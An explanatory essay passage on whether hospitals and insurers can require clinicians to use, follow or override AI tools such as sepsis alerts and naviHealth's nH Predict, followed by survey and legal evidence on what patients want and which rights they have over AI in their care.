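Employers can usually require clinicians to use an AI tool, and they can usually ban tools they haven't approved. It is less clear whether they can make clinicians follow a tool's recommendations, partly because employers seldom acknowledge trying to. In the best-documented disputes, the hospitals and the insurer all say that clinicians make the final decision. But a nurse who needs a doctor's permission to reject an alert, or a case manager whose targets come from an algorithm, may have little choice in practice.

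### Four kinds of instruction

Suppose a hospital installs software that warns of sepsis. Its managers could give the nurses any of four instructions:

| Instruction | What a nurse must do | What she can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | Read each alert and check the patient | Whether to act on the alert |
| Follow its output | Start the sepsis protocol after every alert | Nothing, unless she refuses |
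| Justify every override | Start the protocol or record a reason for not starting it | Whether to act, though rejecting the alert means extra work and leaves a record |
| Do not use the tool | Watch for sepsis without the software | How to assess and care for the patient, but not whether to have the software's help |

A hospital can also require nurses to get a doctor's permission to override an alert. This is much stricter than asking nurses for a reason, because the doctor makes the decision, and the nurse may have to follow the protocol until the doctor calls back.

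### When an alert becomes an order

In 2023 Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described such a rule to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, software flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. But she said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, that only a doctor could approve an override, and that she might face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood despite the risk of infection and extra costs for him, and the test found no sepsis.

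UC Davis replied that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. It said a nurse who strongly disagrees should use her judgement and contact the physician, and would face discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care". In both accounts the nurse calls a doctor, but they differ on whether she was free to refuse. A nurse who believes she can't refuse will act on that belief, whatever the written policy says.

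The negative test doesn't show that the protocol was bad. In the independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model described earlier, about 88% of alerts were false, but nurses who tested every flagged patient would still find about one case of sepsis in every eight tests. That may be worthwhile for a disease that kills quickly. But a rule that is right for most patients can be wrong for those with leukaemia, so nurses need a quick way to make exceptions.

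The threat of discipline can influence nurses even if the hospital never carries it out. Suppose a nurse thinks an alert has a 95% chance of being wrong. She may lose her job if she rejects it and it turns out to be right, but if she follows it and it turns out to be wrong, she has only obeyed the protocol. Following the alert is safer for her even when it is probably worse for the patient.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse, Adam Hart, who refused an order prompted by an AI alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's AI had flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not cope with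 the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he still refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

The software may have been right that the woman had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment, which came from the protocol. A more accurate alert would not have prevented this dispute, but a protocol with an exception for dialysis patients might have.

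Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, reportedly has a milder rule at its hospital in Modesto, California. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, told Scientific American that bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, and estimated that about half are false. Staff can dismiss an alert after checking the patient, but the checks take nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says its care teams make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and monitors the systems. If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are far more reliable than the Epic model's were. The policy could still do harm if the extra checks delay care for sicker patients, so Kaiser would need to measure those delays as well as the alerts' accuracy.

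In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a US nurses' union, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest, Becker's reported. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 7% of all respondents reported being unable to override such a prompt, and another 8% needed permission.

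In the union's 2024 survey, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated scores to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). A nurse may still be free to ignore a score she can't change, but she has less freedom if the hospital uses it to set the ward's staffing, which affects her whether or not she agrees with the score. Both surveys come from a union that campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, and nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to respond.

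### An insurer's predictions

The most serious allegations about making staff follow an algorithm concern naviHealth, which a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage plans, which provide Medicare benefits through private insurers. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation in a nursing home.

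The news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), the company told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length its algorithm predicted, and later narrowed this to 1%. When employees argued that patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. According to the Online Journalism Awards summary of STAT's series, employees who did not stay close to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

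On a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. The summary describes this as an overall target, so long stays could balance short ones, but one case manager would still find it very hard to meet. Suppose the predictions are right on average, actual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, and she has 100 patients. Even if every patient went home on the right day, her average would miss the target about five times out of six. Across 10,000 patients, the company would miss it only about 3% of the time. The target might be a reasonable check on the whole company, but whether one employee meets it is mostly luck, unless she changes patients' stays to do so.

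UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides anything. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that its predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a tool for planning care. It says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but not deny it. According to the memorandum, they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who review each patient individually.

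This arrangement doesn't rule out pressure from the algorithm. A coordinator with a length-of-stay target has a reason to refer a case to a physician when the patient's stay exceeds the target, even if she might otherwise have approved more days. A physician would still make every denial, but the target would affect which cases the physician saw.

Patients and their families have sued, and in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they allege that the company disciplines or fires employees who depart from the predictions. They cite a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. They also say that patients won more than 80% of their appeals against refusals of prior authorisation.

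It's unclear how much of this striking rise was due to nH Predict, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures when it took over these reviews in July 2019. UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for two kinds of post-acute care, inpatient rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. The appeal figure covers only people who appealed, and they may have had stronger cases than those who didn't.

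Federal law barred several of the claims, leaving only those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The court is therefore unlikely to settle whether an employer may punish a clinician for disagreeing with an algorithm, but the case could produce good evidence on whether UnitedHealth did so. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. It also required documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code.

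A trial is at least a year away. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

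### Schedules and surveillance

An employer can restrict nurses' judgement without telling them how to treat patients. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. It lists the AI tools nurses encounter and examines three in depth: Timpani, which schedules shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and charting software from Epic, which supplies electronic health records.

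The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of several real nurses. She had asked not to work a shift, but works it anyway because she could find nobody able to override the scheduling system. That night, she deals with at least eight kinds of AI and spends much of her time correcting their output. Wells and Park argue that it is too narrow to test only whether such tools meet technical benchmarks, because the tools also change what nurses do and who has power over nurses.

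A composite character can't show how often these things happen, and the institute is a critic of the AI industry. But scheduling software can affect patients as much as a diagnostic tool does. If it assigns too few nurses to a ward, those on duty have less time to check alerts and are more likely to accept or ignore them without looking.

Nurses at several locations of HCA, a US hospital company, have also complained that Timpani ignored their shift preferences, and they raised concerns about staffing (Twenter, 2026, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*). Employers and suppliers answer such criticism mainly by pointing to consultation. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and the Mayo Clinic help shape AI investments and tool design. An Epic spokesperson told Tone Madison, a Wisconsin news site, that "nurse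 input is at the core" of its development process. Consultation can improve the software, but it doesn't help a nurse who needs someone to change her shift that night.

Employers can also record how clinicians respond to the advice. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. Behavioural tracking is broader than tracking overrides, but a hospital that logs alerts can easily count how often each nurse rejects them.

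A simple count of overrides would be misleading. Suppose two nurses each receive 100 sepsis alerts and judge every one correctly. The nurse on a general ward rejects 60, while the nurse on a cancer ward rejects 85 because the disease triggers more false alerts. To compare the nurses fairly, a manager would have to follow up a sample of their decisions, including accepted alerts, and check whether they were correct.

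### Forbidding AI

In 2023 UC Davis gave patients on its bone marrow transplant unit the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led nowhere. Managers had suggested that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she pointed out that the first signs are usually drowsiness, slurred speech or poor balance, none of which it measured.

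US hospitals often have to make these judgements themselves because AI tools, unlike drugs, have no single gatekeeper. Some, such as Stanford Health Care and Mount Sinai in New York, have brought development in-house to build their own tools and test those of outside suppliers. A safe tool can still not be worth buying. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked what return a hospital gets from note-taking software that saves six minutes a day.

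A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot sends private information to a company that may have no contract with her hospital, and US privacy law generally requires such a contract. The hospital also has no record of what she asked or which model she used, so if the advice harms a patient, the hospital will struggle to find out what went wrong or defend itself in court.

A ban is hard to enforce when doctors can use AI on their own phones. The German GP trainees described earlier mostly used free apps on their own devices. If a practice like theirs banned chatbots, some doctors would probably keep using them and stop mentioning it, which would leave their colleagues less able to catch mistakes. A blanket ban also treats very different risks alike. A doctor can ask which antibiotics interact with warfarin without revealing anything about her patient, but uploading the whole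 record reveals a great deal.

Banning AI can also make care worse. In the Google study mentioned earlier, primary care doctors followed guidelines more often when they had AI advice. An employer that forbids such advice to protect privacy should therefore try to provide a safer version. A tool that the hospital runs can keep patient data under the hospital's control and leave a log that the hospital can check. Stanford's ChatEHR, for example, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record. One physician said it found buried information that helped a team diagnose a cancer patient, though one success doesn't show that the tool improves care overall.

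### The Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* on 9 October 2025. At a committee hearing, Markey spoke of nurses who cannot override software without a superior's permission, according to MeriTalk. National Nurses United supports the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

The bill covers hospitals, health insurers and others that employ health professionals, as well as doctors who have admitting privileges at a hospital without being its employees. It applies to most software that makes predictions or recommendations, including software that merely applies clinical guidelines. The Senate text would require employers that use such software to:

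- adopt a policy that stops its output from replacing a professional's independent judgement
- let professionals override it promptly when they judge this appropriate for the patient
- keep from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional follows or rejects it
- train staff in how to use it, when and how to override it, and where it may be biased
- set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a place for any union, that meets at least every three months

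Employers could not punish anyone for an override that met these rules. The bill's definition of punishment includes bad performance reviews, worse schedules and missed promotions, as well as dismissal. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue, even if they had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration.

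The bill would probably have helped Beebe, if her account of the rules is right, because it makes the professional's judgement the standard. But it protects only people acting within their scope of practice (the work their licence allows), so a hospital might argue that a nurse still needs a doctor's approval to skip a test. Hart might have had more trouble because he objected to the fluids the protocol required, which is different from overriding the sepsis flag.

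naviHealth's coordinators and medical directors would also be covered, because the bill includes people who decide on insurance coverage. Their employer could not fire them for departing from a prediction in a way that met the bill's rules. It could, however, try setting a target of 17 days for a certain type of patient without mentioning the algorithm. If 17 days happened to be what the algorithm predicted, staff would be under much the same pressure, and they would find it harder to prove that their employer had punished an override.

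The bill's limits on data are its most awkward feature. There is a real danger that managers will rank nurses by how often they obey the software, and the limits would make that harder. But a hospital also needs to know which overrides help patients, and some clinicians override much better than others. The bill lets employers review the software's performance, and a large hospital could publish combined figures that identify nobody. It is less clear whether a supervisor could show a doctor that most of her overrides were mistakes, because the bill doesn't define "sharing". An exception for confidential feedback would fix this.

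Professionals could still be sued for malpractice over their overrides. The bill also gives them no right to use a tool their employer forbids, or to refuse to look at one their employer requires. An employer could probably still ask for a written reason for an override, as long as this didn't delay the override or serve as a punishment.

LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists the bill as pending in the Senate's health committee with three Democratic sponsors. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

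### State laws and union contracts

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional can deny care as medically unnecessary for a state-regulated health plan. The naviHealth dispute shows the weakness of such rules, since UnitedHealth says physicians already make all its denials. Requiring a professional to make the decision doesn't prevent an employer from rewarding them for following the algorithm's suggestions.

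In 2026 the state's legislature considered several more bills on AI in healthcare. According to *Growing use of AI tools has some medical providers on edge* (Bye, 2026), the bills raised questions about the rights of patients, workers and hospitals.

Unions can also negotiate protections directly with employers. At UC Davis, the nurses' contract allowed Beebe to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders before they introduced the BioButton. The discussion didn't stop the launch, but it let nurses ask how quickly they had to respond to alerts and how well the sensor worked on different body types. Beebe says managers had few clear answers.

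About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won a new contract in October 2026. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that it includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) also calls the agreement a first. The nurses had voted 99% in favour of authorising a strike, mainly over staffing. The hospital's owner said it was extremely pleased with the contract and mentioned pay and benefits, but not AI.

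Protecting staffing and judgement together makes sense, because a nurse with too many patients can't properly check the software's output. How much the agreement helps will depend on details such as whether a nurse may reject an alert before a doctor replies, and who settles the matter if a manager objects.

In January 2026, 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections. Some carried signs such as "Pay me like one of your AI robots", according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Mills Rodrigo notes that their union's parent, National Nurses United, accepts that AI could help its members but has opposed its use in hospitals more forcefully than most US unions have in other workplaces. Other unions have more often asked for a say in how employers introduce AI.

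That July, the New York union blamed AI for the loss of 12 nurses' jobs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, as TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports. A right to override AI would not have helped those nurses, because it protects only nurses who still have their jobs. Nurses who fear replacement also need limits on layoffs or guaranteed staffing levels.

### The case for making clinicians follow AI

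Employers have a good argument for more control than nurses' unions want to allow. Suppose two patients have the same early signs of sepsis. One gets a blood test within minutes because her nurse follows an AI alert, and the other waits for hours because his nurse dislikes the software. If following the alert leads to better results on average, the hospital can't justify the delay to the second patient by appealing to his nurse's autonomy. Hospitals already require staff to follow infection-control rules for a similar reason.

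Evidence on what happens when clinicians override AI strengthens the argument. In the ear-disease study described earlier, clinicians were usually wrong when they rejected the AI's diagnosis. The Kenyan clinical officers rarely followed the tool's most serious warnings in full, although experts judged most of those warnings sound. If an employer lets every clinician ignore a better tool, some patients will probably receive worse care.

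CONCERN, developed at Columbia University, has the most impressive evidence of any warning system that nurses use. It infers that a patient may be deteriorating from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write down. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* reports that it reduced deaths and sepsis in a randomised trial across 74 clinical units. This is far better evidence than hospitals have for most AI tools, and it makes a strong case for requiring nurses to look at the warnings.

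Going further and making nurses follow CONCERN in place of their own judgement would be a mistake, though, because the system learns from that judgement. If nurses began checking only the patients it had flagged, it would lose much of the information it needs to find the others. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston told its nurses that the tool was there to support their judgement, and a warning prompts them to work out what is wrong. Patricia Dykes, who directs research at the hospital's patient safety centre, argues that AI used this way can increase nurses' autonomy. This seems right, since a warning gives a nurse grounds to call a doctor who might otherwise dismiss her worry.

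For most tools, asking clinicians for a short reason when they reject the AI's advice would be a better rule than requiring obedience. In the earlier example of an AI that checked 10,000 patients for a disease, 495 of the alerts were false. If nurses correctly rejected all of them and spent one minute explaining each rejection, the explanations would take about eight hours in total, which is little time for learning where the software goes wrong. Real systems can repeat the same alert many times, so a hospital should ask for a reason only once per patient. It should also avoid punishing honest mistakes, or nurses will write whatever is safest for them.

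In *High Hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2020), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley argue that AI weakens the medical profession's bargaining power in the long run. A hospital has to listen when doctors object to a policy because it depends on their expertise, and it depends on them less once software can supply some of that expertise.

An employer might be tempted by the price of AI. Mills Rodrigo reports that a virtual nurse from Nvidia and the company Hippocratic AI costs $9 an hour to operate, while registered nurses earn about $40. But the savings so far can be small. Mount Sinai says that Sofiya, an AI agent that phones patients before heart procedures, saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, which is roughly nine hours a week, or a quarter of a full-time job. A nurse at the hospital testified that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work.

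The Pittsburgh nurses' success also suggests that clinicians still have considerable bargaining power. Along with the AI agreement, they won average raises of nearly 16% over three years, at a time when the hospital was treating more and sicker patients. This doesn't refute Sparrow and Hatherley's argument, which is about what happens once hospitals need fewer experts, but it does suggest that clinicians who want a say over AI should negotiate for it now, while a strike would still hurt hospitals.

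### Less is known about doctors

Almost all of these accounts come from nurses, and many reached the public through their unions. Hospitals give doctors authority that nurses lack. At UC Davis, a doctor could approve the override that Beebe said she could not make herself. At St. Rose, a doctor ended the argument by ordering another drug. Many US states also restrict companies from practising medicine, which gives doctors' clinical decisions some protection from managers, although hospitals are often exempt.

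Doctors may still come under pressure through budgets, bonuses and comparisons with colleagues. The German and Dutch hospital doctors described earlier expected this, but they were mostly making predictions. The nearest thing to a documented case involves naviHealth's medical directors, who review insurance coverage for other doctors' patients. The records that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could show whether the directors' pay, evaluations or jobs depended on agreeing with the algorithm.

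## What do patients want, and can they demand or refuse AI?

When a doctor and AI disagree, most patients want a doctor to decide, and few say they would follow the software. But about a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health, and AI advice can change which test people want even when a doctor advises against that test. Adults who can make their own decisions may refuse a treatment, whether a doctor or AI recommends it. They have much less legal power to decide whether their doctor uses AI, and almost none to make the doctor follow it.

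### Whom patients say they would follow

*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch et al., 2021) surveyed 229 patients due to have CT or MRI scans in Cologne in early 2020. If a doctor and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% wanted to follow the doctor and 2.6% the AI. Another 24.5% were undecided and 6.1% didn't answer. The paper's headline figure of 96.2% for the doctor excludes both groups. The patients rated AI above doctors on only one task, planning treatment according to the latest science.

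A 2026 UK survey gave people the option of a second opinion if an AI approved by the National Health Service disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis. Most (55%) wanted a second doctor to review the case before any decision, and only 7% would follow the AI because it might be more accurate (King's Health Partners, 2026). The majority favoured something close to Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement.

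The rise from 2.6% to 7% is weak evidence that opinion has changed, because the two surveys covered different countries and offered different options. Many of the undecided patients in Cologne might have chosen a second doctor if the survey had offered that option. Medichecks' *The AI-doctor dilemma* found a much higher share, with 23.8% of 940 customers saying they would follow AI over their doctor and 41.7% saying they wouldn't know whom to believe. But Medichecks is a private testing company, and its customers may be unusually willing to look beyond their GP.

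People also seem to prefer doctors who work without AI. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 62.8% of 524 respondents would most trust a complex diagnosis from a doctor relying only on her own expertise. Another 26.7% preferred a doctor who made her own diagnosis and then checked it with AI, and 7.8% preferred an AI whose diagnosis a doctor reviewed. Most respondents chose the arrangement that usually does worst in experiments where the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

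People's trust in doctors over AI depends on the doctor's condition. King's College London's *use of ai in healthcare* reports that 58% of the UK public trusted a doctor more than AI to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. The figure fell to 45% if the doctor was at the end of a long and busy shift.

### When people have a scan result in front of them

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, tested a more concrete disagreement. They asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a screening scan had found a small nodule in one lung. Participants could wait six months for a repeat scan or have a more detailed one immediately. The researchers randomly varied the advice. Advice to wait came with an estimated cancer risk of 1–2%, and advice to have the immediate scan came with an estimate of 5–15%.

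| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Share who chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | No AI | 37.0% |
| Wait | Wait | 36.7% |
| Wait | Scan now | 52.1% |
| Scan now | Wait | 64.5% |

An AI's recommendation of an immediate scan raised demand for one by about 15 percentage points, compared with the group that both the AI and the radiologist told to wait. A radiologist's recommendation raised it by 28 points, nearly twice as much, which fits the surveys. But when only the AI recommended the scan, just over half of the participants chose it, although more than a third would have wanted it anyway. People seem to have leaned towards whichever adviser recommended more urgent action.

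Participants rated the radiologist 6.8 out of 10 on average when she recommended less testing than the AI, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. They did not rate her lower for recommending more testing than the AI. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, but if real patients react the same way, a radiologist who cares about her ratings has a reason to accept alerts she believes are false.

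Agreement with AI can make a doctor look better. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people who had used AI to diagnose themselves often trusted their doctor more when the doctor and the AI agreed. In an experiment described in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), 135 US adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex seemed more credible when a second AI agreed, and lazier when it disagreed. Judging a doctor by agreement with AI is reasonable if the AI is accurate, but patients would feel just as reassured if both made the same mistake.

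### What patients do

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. In a poll the same month by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 29% used AI for health information monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

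Most of these people still see clinicians. In an earlier poll, KFF (2026) found that 58% of adults who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of the others probably had nothing that needed a visit. But some people may have no other source of advice. Among those who used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

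Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 51% of adults have used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. If only about a third of adults use AI for health, the 51% may be a share of those users rather than of all adults.

In KFF's poll, 65% of AI users said that one reason they used it, if only a minor one, was that its information was as reliable as a provider's. Someone can believe that and still want a doctor to decide about a tumour, so the polls don't show that people prefer AI to doctors. Some survey questions are also about disagreements between AI and doctors, which many users never experience because they use the chatbot to prepare for an appointment or to understand what the doctor told them.

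### Patients who bring an answer with them

In an August 2026 survey of 1,333 people in China, 92.0% had asked AI about an illness or for medical advice, and 69.7% said they take its advice to their doctor (经济观察报, *先问AI再看医生* ["Ask AI first, then see the doctor"], 2026). Some patients ask the doctor why her answer differs from the AI's. A spoof hospital notice that spread online directed patients already diagnosed by Doubao, a popular chatbot, to two rival chatbots for a second opinion.

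Doctors elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey described by Medical Economics (2026), 68% of physicians had seen more patients requesting a specific therapy by name. AI may not be the only cause, since drug advertising in the US also encourages such requests. In a company survey, Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, just under 60% of patients said their clinicians engaged openly with the information they brought.

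A doctor has good reason to be wary of an answer that a patient got from AI at home, even if the AI outscores her in experiments. The Chinese article describes an Oxford study in which nearly 1,300 people in the UK worked through ten common medical scenarios. Three language models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the full written cases. People who described the same cases to the models in their own words identified relevant conditions less than 34.5% of the time. They left out details, and the models didn't prompt for them as a doctor would.

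Those models were old, and AMIE has roughly matched doctors at collecting information. But a doctor who sees a chatbot's diagnosis should still find out what the patient told the chatbot. She could then add her examination findings and ask it again.

### Patients who think less of a doctor for using AI

Pressure also comes from patients who dislike the technology. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Each person saw one of four randomly assigned versions, which differed only in whether they mentioned AI and what the doctor used it for, and then rated the doctor from 1 to 5. The figures in brackets are Cohen's *d*, the difference from the no-AI version in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

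| | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 (0.16) | 3.66 (0.22) | 3.58 (0.30) |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 (0.26) | 3.62 (0.30) | 3.61 (0.32) |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 (0.28) | 3.82 (0.22) | 3.72 (0.34) |
| Willingness to book an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 (0.28) | 3.16 (0.40) | 3.15 (0.41) |

Every difference from the no-AI version was statistically significant, but none was large. The treatment version's *d* of 0.41 means that about 61% of the time, a random person who saw no mention of AI would be keener to book than a random person who saw that version. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The kind of AI made no significant difference, so doctors may lose some patients by advertising that they use AI, even for paperwork.

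In a follow-up experiment, 1,030 US adults saw advertisements for doctors who said either that they used AI or that they never did. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, found that people rated the AI users as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to follow their treatment plans. No group saw an advertisement that didn't mention AI, so part of this gap may come from people favoring doctors who promised never to use it.

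The drop in willingness to follow treatment could matter more than the ratings. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the share of correct treatment plans from 70% to 80%, but learning about the AI cuts the share of patients who follow their plan from 80% to 70%. The share of patients who follow a correct plan would then be 56% with or without AI.

The penalty was larger among people under 45, although younger adults use health chatbots more than older adults do. Reis and colleagues suggest this is because younger people know more about AI's limits. Younger people may also see little point in paying a doctor to consult a tool they can use themselves. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the age difference needs confirming.

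Advertisements are also a poor guide to how patients treat a doctor they know. Participants in focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if she used AI, and many took it as a sign that she was keeping up to date. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of more than 12,000 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* (Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, found that satisfaction dropped more often in simulated or AI-heavy scenarios. Only six of those studies involved AI in actual use.

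The advertisements also didn't say how good the AI was. In the experiment on hypothetical visits described earlier, people were much more likely to choose a visit that included an AI performing above specialist level. Doctors' fear of losing credibility by using AI is therefore reasonable, but they may avoid much of the damage by explaining what the software does and how well it performs.

### The trouble with telling patients

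In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% of US adults say it is extremely or very important that providers tell them if they are using AI. About 80% want to know if it analyses their scans, makes a diagnosis or explains lab results, and 56% want to know even if it only schedules appointments. Many (46%) aren't sure whether a provider has ever used AI in their care. 53% think they have little or no say over its use, and 63% want more.

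Together, these answers and the advertising experiments show that an honest doctor is at a disadvantage. Her patients want her to disclose her use of AI, but some will think less of her when she does, while a colleague who says nothing avoids that judgment. Requiring every doctor to disclose would remove much of the disadvantage. It might also make disclosure less alarming, because patients would soon learn that most doctors use AI for something.

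Disclosure has limits, because a patient can know that AI was used and still agree to a treatment without knowing that the software left another one off the list. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, asks what consent means if AI has already shaped which options a patient sees. Olenski wants patients to be able to correct the facts the AI relied on and reach a person with authority to reconsider the result. Both would help more than a line on a consent form saying that AI was used.

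### Which rights exist

Patients and ethicists claim several different rights over AI, and only some of them have any force in law.

| Claimed right | Legal position |
|---|---|
| To refuse a treatment | Well established for adults who can make their own decisions |
| To know that a clinician is using AI | Law in some places. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |
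| To have a human decide | Partly law. The EU restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and Illinois bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy |
| To have a doctor diagnose without AI | An ethical argument, apparently without a general legal right anywhere |
| To have a doctor use or follow a more accurate AI | An ethical argument, apparently without a general legal right anywhere |

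The US government's HTI-1 rule also requires transparency about predictive algorithms in certified health record software. But as Olenski notes, it doesn't cover every algorithm or consumer tool, and it doesn't give patients a general right to know when a doctor uses AI.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to a human decision. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It would not normally cover software that advises a doctor. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as the decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. It is unclear whether Article 22 would cover diagnostic software that a doctor almost always defers to.

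In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to refuse AI because doctors help patients form their preferences and act on them, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients can reasonably worry about what AI will do to healthcare as a whole. Participants in US focus groups held in 2019 and 2020 wanted to be able to opt out of AI and dispute its recommendations, as Richardson, Smith and colleagues reported in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021).

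Ploug and Holm's first reason is much stronger against AI that replaces the doctor than against AI that advises her. Their second reason is weaker if the system has a good record with patients like the one refusing it. But patients don't need good reasons to refuse a drug, so it would be odd to require them for refusing AI.

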